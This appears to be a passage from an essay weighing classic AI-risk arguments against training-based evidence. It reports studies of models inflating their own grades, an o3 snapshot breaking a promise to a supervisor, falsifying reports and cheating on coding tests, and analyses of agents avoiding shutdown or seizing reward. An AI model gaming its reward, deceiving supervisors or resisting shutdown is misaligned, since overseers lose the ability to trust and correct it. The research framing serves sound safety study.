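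Bostrom's warning about wireheading still holds for an agent that plans, wants reward, and understands where its reward comes from, because such an agent has a reason to seize the source. His word "inherent" claims more than that, because it implies that the wanting is automatic. The REINFORCE robot learns to press the button only if it happens to explore the office during training, so the prediction that it will press because pressing scores best fails check (a). The prediction that a planning robot will press passes (a), because a rough model of the wire is enough, but fails (b), because a robot that can't look ahead won't think of it.

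Bostrom concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising, which was a poor forecast of its usefulness. But he was asking how to give a superintelligence its final values, and the success of training GPT-4 with human feedback doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can do that.

### Do trained models pursue the grader?

People can now test whether a modern system wants reward, though cheating is weak evidence that it does. Coding models often find ways to pass tests without solving the problem, but a model may have learned a narrow trick, such as marking hard tests to be skipped, without ever considering who grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and added that good behavior doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a model that cares a great deal about its grader can behave well for that reason.

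Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested language models that could control their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE on arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news stories. In one condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the last, the model's own grade was its reward.

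Models whose self-assigned grades set their reward soon gave themselves nearly full marks. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality was near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the model graded externally. Self-grades on summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the gap existed without any incentive to inflate grades. Mistral kept getting 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

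Africa and Ting also proved that if one action always yields the maximum reward and honest work yields less, the best policy takes that action every time. Their models behaved as the proof predicts, but so would the REINFORCE robot after it had wandered into the office. A model can easily stumble on giving itself top marks, and training then strongly reinforces doing so. The experiment shows that models will use a reward channel left open to them, but not whether they do so out of habit or a desire for reward.

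Telling them apart requires changing what a model believes about its reward and watching whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Because a capable model may recognize a direct statement about what its grader wants as a test, they instead trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers written as though a particular claim were true.

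One copy of a model read documents in which the grader, the program that scores outputs during training, prefers one way of writing code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. Another copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies write code differently, the researchers can see whose preference each one followed. The documents give the two parties opposite preferences because, in early trials that included only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please its users looked just like one trying to please its grader.

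The researchers applied the method to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. The disagreements they tested were purely about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whoever was on the other side. The snapshots changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against an invented European law.

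The next experiment tested behavior that matters more than the use of quotation marks. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish the job without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the job and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the job finished.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
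|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% is close to its ordinary behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed that behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempts the model to falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose behaviour they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had learned the cheating less strongly. A model the researchers had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of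 tasks. They attributed this to the model's training rather than the measurement, but it makes small gaps hard to interpret.

The late o3 snapshot behaves like the planning robot, since its behavior follows its beliefs about reward. In one example, which the researchers say they picked by hand, a user asks for a random odd number while a stray block of data shows a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. This nearly matches Turner's example of reward without the pizza. His 2024 statement that no such system existed no longer holds.

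Reward-seeking didn't arise quite as Bostrom described, though. A language model has read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before its reinforcement training starts, so it already has computations about reward that training can strengthen. Turner conceded in 2025 that his original argument had missed this, and said that experiments would have to settle the question.

The study's limits affect how much of Bostrom's warning it supports. It covers one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots had no safety training. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, but Bostrom's claim was about final goals. The test also gave models no chance to take over their grader, so it doesn't show whether a model that seeks the grader's approval would also try to seize control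 of the grading.

A reader of the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* pointed to a different kind of test, which Anthropic had reported for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's researchers found and weakened internal signals that tracked the presence of a grader. The models then earned less reward, which suggests the signals had been helping them earn it. But the changes in behaviour were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious rise in misconduct.

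## Do the classic arguments say what training will produce?

The passage Turner attacked is unusual, because the early writers seldom said what training would produce. Turner thought Bostrom had assumed too much about training, while other critics complain that the early writers said too little about it. They described what a capable agent with a bad goal would do, but hardly explained why anyone would end up building one. The two checks can't settle this complaint, because an argument that never mentions training can't depend on how well training works.

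### Where the goals were supposed to come from

Yudkowsky expected people to design an AI's goal system. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a mind with a few "supergoals" and many subgoals that matter only for what they lead to. In his example, option A is worth 23.75 and its alternative 8.94, so the mind picks A, and the difference is 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29, as a subgoal. Beliefs stay separate from desires, so a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Once it learns better, it will use water, but its desire for a wet sponge will not have changed.

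He didn't want programmers to write out everything the AI should value. He divided the work into three problems: getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly ("content"), getting it to learn what is friendly ("acquisition"), and getting it to want to learn that ("structure"). He thought only structure was a special problem, because acquisition was a lot like other AI problems and people would have to solve it anyway before any AI was intelligent enough to be dangerous. Given an excellent design, he thought, programmers might need to do little more than answer the AI's questions about hypothetical cases.

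The same book describes an automatic search in which somebody copies an AI many times, mutates the copies at random, and breeds from the best chess players. Yudkowsky thought that with enough computing power, say 10²⁵ operations per second, this might produce a superintelligence, though probably not a friendly one. The AI's original supergoals would eventually be reduced to "Win at chess", because the others would not improve its results. It would evolve an instinct for protecting pawns, but none for protecting its own memory, because nothing in the tournament would threaten its memory.

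The 2001 prediction comes close to claiming that whatever a search produces will have the search's own objective. Six years later, Yudkowsky argued nearly the opposite about human evolution. The prediction fails check (a), because random mutation needs a long time to remove goals that do no harm. He also hedged it, writing that he didn't know what the resulting superintelligence would be.

He gave the subject only a few pages because he didn't think a good project would use evolution. If a machine has 1,000 units of computing power and testing a change uses 10, it can spend 990 units thinking about one change, or 90 on each of ten. He thought careful thought would usually beat many near-blind tries, and could hardly imagine a mature AI using evolution to produce anything bigger than a sorting routine. But he worried that people who did use evolution might have ten times the money and hardware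 of their nearest rivals, and might win because of it. This worry was the better forecast, since today's leading systems come from gradient descent, a search that runs on enormous amounts of hardware.

Bostrom devoted a chapter to this question. *Superintelligence 20* lists the first five methods he considered for giving an AI values. Three are writing the values out by hand, evolutionary selection and reinforcement learning. A fourth would build in a mechanism for acquiring values from experience, as people seem to do. The last, "motivational scaffolding", would give the AI temporary goals and replace them once its concepts were rich enough to express the intended ones.

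He then turned to value learning, which Dewey had proposed in 2011. *Superintelligence 21*, from the same reading group, contrasts it with reinforcement learning, using the example of an owner who sometimes calls the AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to want to hear the word, while a value learner treats the word as a clue to something hidden that it cares about.

Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that its owner wants the books shelved by author or by size. It shelves a few by author, and the owner calls this friendly. The owner would say this 90% of the time if they want author order, and 10% of the time if they want size order. The AI's confidence in author order rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If the AI had tricked the owner into saying "friendly", the owner would have been equally likely to say it in either case, so the AI's confidence would have stayed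 at 50% and it would have gained nothing from the trick.

Bostrom considered several ways to define the hidden values an AI would have to learn. Yudkowsky suggested whatever concept people's words refer to. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested the values that a mathematically specified copy of a real person would report if given vast computing power to think them over. Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" would have the AI adopt whatever some other AI elsewhere in the universe values. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, discussed a more ordinary method, learning values from labelled training data.

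One member of the reading group objected that an AI trained on labels can't tell "deserves the label" from "gets the label", so stealing the button that gives out labels would fit its training just as well. Another replied that an AI that already sees labels as evidence about something else would have no reason to steal the button. The reply is correct about the agent Bostrom described. But the objection is about why training would produce that agent instead of one that steals the button, and Bostrom's proposal doesn't address this because it starts with the agent already trained.

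### Did Bostrom imagine only hand-coded goals?

Belrose wrote in 2023 that *Superintelligence* had aged poorly because Bostrom mostly assumed that people would program an AI's values by hand, whereas modern systems learn values from human-generated data. A reader pointed out that the book discusses value learning. Belrose answered that "mostly" allowed for this, and that Bostrom had in mind something like Stuart Russell's approach, in which a machine infers what people want from their behavior, rather than language models or imitation.

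Bostrom thought it hopeless to code anything as complicated as human values directly and so considered other methods, which means the stronger claim that he imagined only hand-coding is false. Belrose is right on the narrower point that Bostrom didn't consider a system that absorbs human concepts from a huge body of writing before anybody tries to give it goals. The failures that readers remember, like the AI that paralyses people's faces into smiles, also begin with a programmer who specifies a goal badly.

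In a review that *Superintelligence 20* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that getting an AI to understand ethics as people now do was one of the easier problems in AI, and that an AI couldn't manipulate people well without that understanding. He proposed choosing admirable dead people whose biographies the AI has read, then telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't change their minds. One reader thought the AI could rewrite the biographies. Another answered that it would have no reason to if its designers made it care about the people instead of the books.

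Language models have since shown that Davis was right that an AI could understand morality. But he saw little difficulty in getting such an AI to follow it, which was the step Bostrom worried about.

### Can capability come first and goals later?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, developed the complaint about training most fully in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He objected to a picture in which AI becomes steadily more intelligent while a separate project tries to work out which goals to give it before time runs out. He rejected the popular objection that a superintelligence would know better than to make paperclips.

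Bostrom did describe roughly this situation. He pointed out that an unintelligent AI may be unable to represent human values, and that a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change the values it already has. That leaves only a limited period for giving an AI human values.

Garfinkel thought that in practice the same work gives a system both its goals and its abilities. Bending a thermostat's metal strip the right way makes it "aim" at a steady temperature and lets it maintain one. A reinforcement learner starts out behaving more or less at random, and feedback gradually gives it both an apparent purpose and some skill.

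He imagined developers training a house-cleaning robot with a reward for removing dust. The robot tears open sofa cushions for the dust inside and throws out dusty valuables. The developers can't write a better rule, because what people want from a cleaner is too subtle to code. Until they find some way to teach it, they have nothing to sell, and no sane person would keep improving the robot until it became superintelligent. Not knowing how to specify goals therefore delays capable products too, so there is less of a race between capability and the ability to specify goals. *Superintelligence 20* mentions a similar, earlier point by Russell, who regarded giving an AI the right values as part of AI research, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research.

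Garfinkel saw two ways this could fail. First, the damage from a bad city plan may be hard to see, so developers might know how to make a city-planning AI look sensible without knowing how to make it safe. Second, somebody who wants a destructive machine might not mind that its goals are terrible.

This is a good argument against the literal paperclip story, but it works less well for language models. Developers first train these models on an enormous amount of text and then shape them with human feedback and other rewards, so the models gain much of their ability before anyone tries to set their goals. The separation between ability and goals is only partial, because the later stage also adds skill and the text already shapes how the model behaves.

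Garfinkel's argument also depends on AI improving gradually enough for people to see trouble coming. Bostrom had argued that a catastrophe was likely because an AI could have the wrong goals and a sudden jump in its capability would keep people from correcting them in time. Tom Adamczewski noted in 2019 that later writers often dropped the jump, but he thought they had only sketched arguments to replace it.

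### The theses rewritten as claims about training

Garfinkel objected to an assumption he called the "process orthogonality thesis". In 2021 Ngo stated it more precisely and also rewrote Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis as a claim about training.

| Thesis | Bostrom's version | Ngo's version |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. | One part of the process that builds an AI makes it intelligent and another gives it goals, and developers can vary either part a great deal without much affecting how well the other works. |
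| Instrumental convergence | Agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. | Training in a wide range of environments will produce systems that aim at the same things, such as survival and resources. |

Ngo thought people should judge the new orthogonality thesis separately for each way of building AI. It holds for a simple game-playing program that searches ahead and scores the outcomes, because reversing the sign of every score makes the program equally good at losing. It doesn't hold for Deep Blue, whose designers built in many rules of thumb that help only with winning at chess. It looks even less plausible for ordinary machine learning, because a system trained on a very simple task never acquires complicated skills. Ngo thought it could be mostly true of a model that learns from a large body of text and gets its goals in a later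 stage of training, but he considered that an open empirical question.

The new convergence thesis is a prediction about the systems people will actually get. Ngo distinguished two ways it could come true. An AI might learn some other goal and work out that survival would help, as in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. Or training might make survival and power final goals, because systems that want them score better. The second route passes check (b), which the original thesis fails, because the AI wouldn't have to work anything out. It also passes check (a), because training only has to come across these goals and favour them, not find the best possible system.

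Ngo listed some limits, including that training may take place in a world unlike the real one, and that a system with no chance to improve itself in training won't learn self-improvement as a goal in itself. Yudkowsky's chess-playing AI, which protects its pawns but not its memory, is an early example of the same reasoning. Training also makes small adjustments, so it is unlikely to produce something as elaborate as reward tampering by chance, and an AI would have to think of that by itself. Future AIs may also supply some of the feedback, which makes the training environments hard to foresee.

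One reader doubted that training and use are separate stages, because people keep training systems such as the Go program KataGo while others use them. Ngo accepted that the line would blur but still thought the distinction useful. His version of the thesis predicts what rich environments will produce. Its bigger limitation is that he offered it as a hypothesis, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom had given much evidence for it.

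### From possible to likely

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Yudkowsky gave a short argument for it in 2013, which *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes: if a machine can answer the factual question of which actions would lead to how many paperclips, then connecting its answers to motors makes an agent that pursues paperclips. The 2024 paper accepts this argument but adds that being able to build something is no reason to expect that we will.

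A forum essay from 2022 separated three claims that people make under the name "orthogonality":

- Nearly any goal could go with high intelligence, so a superintelligence needn't be kind.
- There is a substantial chance that the AI people build will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so an AI will almost certainly have goals that are bad for us.

The essayist accused some AI safety advocates of defending the easy first claim and then relying on one of the others. He partly blamed Bostrom's word "orthogonal", since many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In a poll he ran, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Some of them may have meant that neither logically implies the other. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about what is possible.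 These polls are too small to show how common the confusion is.

Bostrom can't have believed the third claim, because he expected simple goals to be easier to build into an AI than human ones. That is a discouraging prediction about how a builder's methods relate to the resulting goals.

The paperclip story requires only that one bad combination of intelligence and values be possible, not that all combinations be equally common, though critics sometimes read the third claim into it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas in living things the two evolved together to serve survival and growth. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence and values are independent in animals. It would also bear on how likely the paperclip story is if people were going to build AI through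 a process similar enough to evolution to tie goals to intelligence in the same way.

### Counting goals

Garfinkel thought writers often went from calling disaster possible to calling it likely by counting goals. Yudkowsky had written in several essays that "for most choices of goals" a rational agent would want resources such as matter and energy. If most goals lead to disaster, it can seem to follow that an AI will probably have a disastrous goal.

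Garfinkel compared this to predicting how engineers will build an aeroplane. If a plane has 100 windows and each can be open or shut, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰. Only one has every window shut, and engineers aim for that one. Similarly, most possible preferences about the matter in a room would involve ripping everything apart, since there are far more ways for things to be in pieces than whole, but evolution didn't give Garfinkel such preferences.

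In 2024 Belrose and Pope made a related argument against claims that training will probably produce AI that only pretends to share our goals. Some people had reasoned that many more goals would lead to pretending than to honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning "proves" that neural networks can't learn. In Yudkowsky's example of tiny images, only one of the 64 rules that fit the labels is right about all the unlabelled images, so a learner that picked a rule at random would usually get some wrong. With realistic images, it would have almost no chance of labelling new ones well. Networks do label new photographs well, so they can't be picking at random.

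That is a sound objection to treating a count as a probability. But even a small count shows that the training examples don't determine the goal by themselves. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) describes a game called CoinRun, in which an agent learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. Its behavior in training was consistent with a reward for reaching the coin and with a reward for reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, which was the wrong goal.

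The 2023 paper calls all the goals that would make the agent's behaviour in training the best choice the "training-compatible goal set". It then uses this set to study a new situation in which the agent can accept or avoid being shut down. In a simplified version, shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on leaves three others open, none of which came up in training. If the agent's goal gives each of the four outcomes a random score, shutdown scores highest one time in four, and the agent avoids it the other three times. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, it would accept shutdown one time in a hundred.

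Belrose and Pope's objection applies here, since the result treats the learned goal as roughly a random draw from the goals compatible with training. Developers could include shutdowns in training, which would rule out many of the goals that lead a system to resist shutdown. They could also find that networks tend to learn goals that give a system no reason to resist, in which case the proportion that lead to resistance would be quite different.

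Yudkowsky came closer than anyone else before 2015 to making the counting inference about training when he counted image rules, but he mostly used counting for another purpose. In a 2008 post about the space of possible minds, he observed that if a mind takes up to a trillion bits to describe, then a statement about all minds has about 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false. He concluded that people shouldn't claim that every mind does something, or that no mind does, and counting is good evidence against universal claims like these.

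Bostrom's argument that disaster might be the default also rested mainly on claims about how people build AI. He thought that people would find it very hard to specify good goals, that bad goals would be easier to install, and that tests on a weak AI couldn't reveal what a strong one would do. Any of these could be wrong without any error in counting goals. Garfinkel is right that the phrase "most goals" encouraged readers to skip those claims. It was mostly later writers who counted the goals a training process might produce and treated the count as a forecast.

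### Who has the burden of proof?

Defenders of the old theses say critics have forgotten which beliefs the theses were meant to rebut. One commenter under Ngo's post remembered arguing with thoughtful people who believed that a smarter AI would work out what was right and do it, or that an AI wouldn't lie or take our resources unless it hated us or somebody had programmed it to kill. The orthogonality thesis was an answer to the first belief, and instrumental convergence was an answer to the second. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had originally held a version of the first belief. He thought moral truths would motivate any mind that understood them, so he saw no need for alignment research.

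The defender went further and argued that the theses had shifted the burden of proof. Suppose someone is about to roll an oddly shaped, loaded die, and you think only one symbol brings disaster. Then you learn that all but one do. You should become much more worried, even though you know the die isn't fair. On this view, "most goals are bad" is a reasonable starting assumption for someone who has no idea how people will build AI.

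Ngo agreed that the theses should have changed people's minds, but he thought many people had changed theirs too much. He thought nobody was so ignorant, because we already know that people tend to build things that do what they want. The defender replied that we could just as well compare AI to a new invasive species, or to the side effects of earlier technology.

They disagreed most about whether modest goals are rare. The defender said that every goal people had imagined for a superintelligence led to catastrophe when examined in detail, even "put this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else". Ngo answered that he could have exactly that goal without endangering anyone. He said the difficulty of writing the goal as a safe utility function was weak evidence, since nobody knows how to install a simple utility function in an AI either.

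The defender asked him to imagine waking up in a giant robot on an alien planet, where he is much cleverer than the aliens and they order him to put a berry on a plate. He could easily overpower them and use their computers to help his friends on Earth. He probably wouldn't bother with the berry, but that is because he would also care about his friends. The example shows that an obedient-looking AI with other aims is dangerous, which is a reason to worry about which aims training leaves in an AI, but it doesn't show that an AI can't have a modest goal.

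The defence works as an account of the arguments' historical role, since anyone who believed that intelligence guarantees goodness should have changed their mind on reading Bostrom. It is much weaker as a forecast in 2026, because a starting point chosen in ignorance matters less now that people know a good deal about how developers make AI.

### Is a learned value close enough?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggested that training might capture parts of human value that a person might forget to write down. The early argument that human value is "fragile" was roughly that if one component, such as boredom, were left out, a powerful AI might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace compared this to calling faces fragile because a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person listing human values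 might forget boredom, but a network trained on photographs of faces almost never leaves out a nose.

She used d for the distance between human values and the values an AI learns. People differ in their values too, so d doesn't have to be zero for things to turn out all right. More data should make d smaller. She made an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have learned the right values, because then d could be any size.

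In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares took the pessimistic side of this question. They argued that developers grow an AI instead of designing it, and that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers but not the resulting mind. What the AI ends up wanting, they argued, may be related only in complicated ways to what they trained it to do. One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener with practically no energy. People invented it to satisfy a taste that evolved because sugar supplies energy.

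This fills the gap that Garfinkel and Ngo complained about, since it is explicitly a claim about training. But unpredictable results imply catastrophe only if most of the likely ones are bad, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think they are. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that year that failing to get exactly what you train for is different from getting something disastrous. Like Pope, he pointed out that developers can correct a system as they go, which evolution couldn't.

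Grace's faces support MacAskill's view, but they come from a generator that produces typical examples. A capable agent might instead look for whatever scores highest under the values it has learned, as the courier firm's program did when it chose vans at three in the morning. So a small d can be harmless in an AI that behaves much like the people it learned from, but serious in one that searches hard for the highest-scoring option.

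Grace also had doubts about that kind of searching. She imagined a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably produce a tidy house, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy or try to make itself more consistent. She guessed that the systems of 2022 were more like this robot than like utility maximizers. Buyers may also prefer such systems because strong maximizers could cause nasty surprises. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

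But she didn't think customers would stop at the safest point. A firm that sells a more aggressive system gets the benefits, while some of the harm falls on other people.
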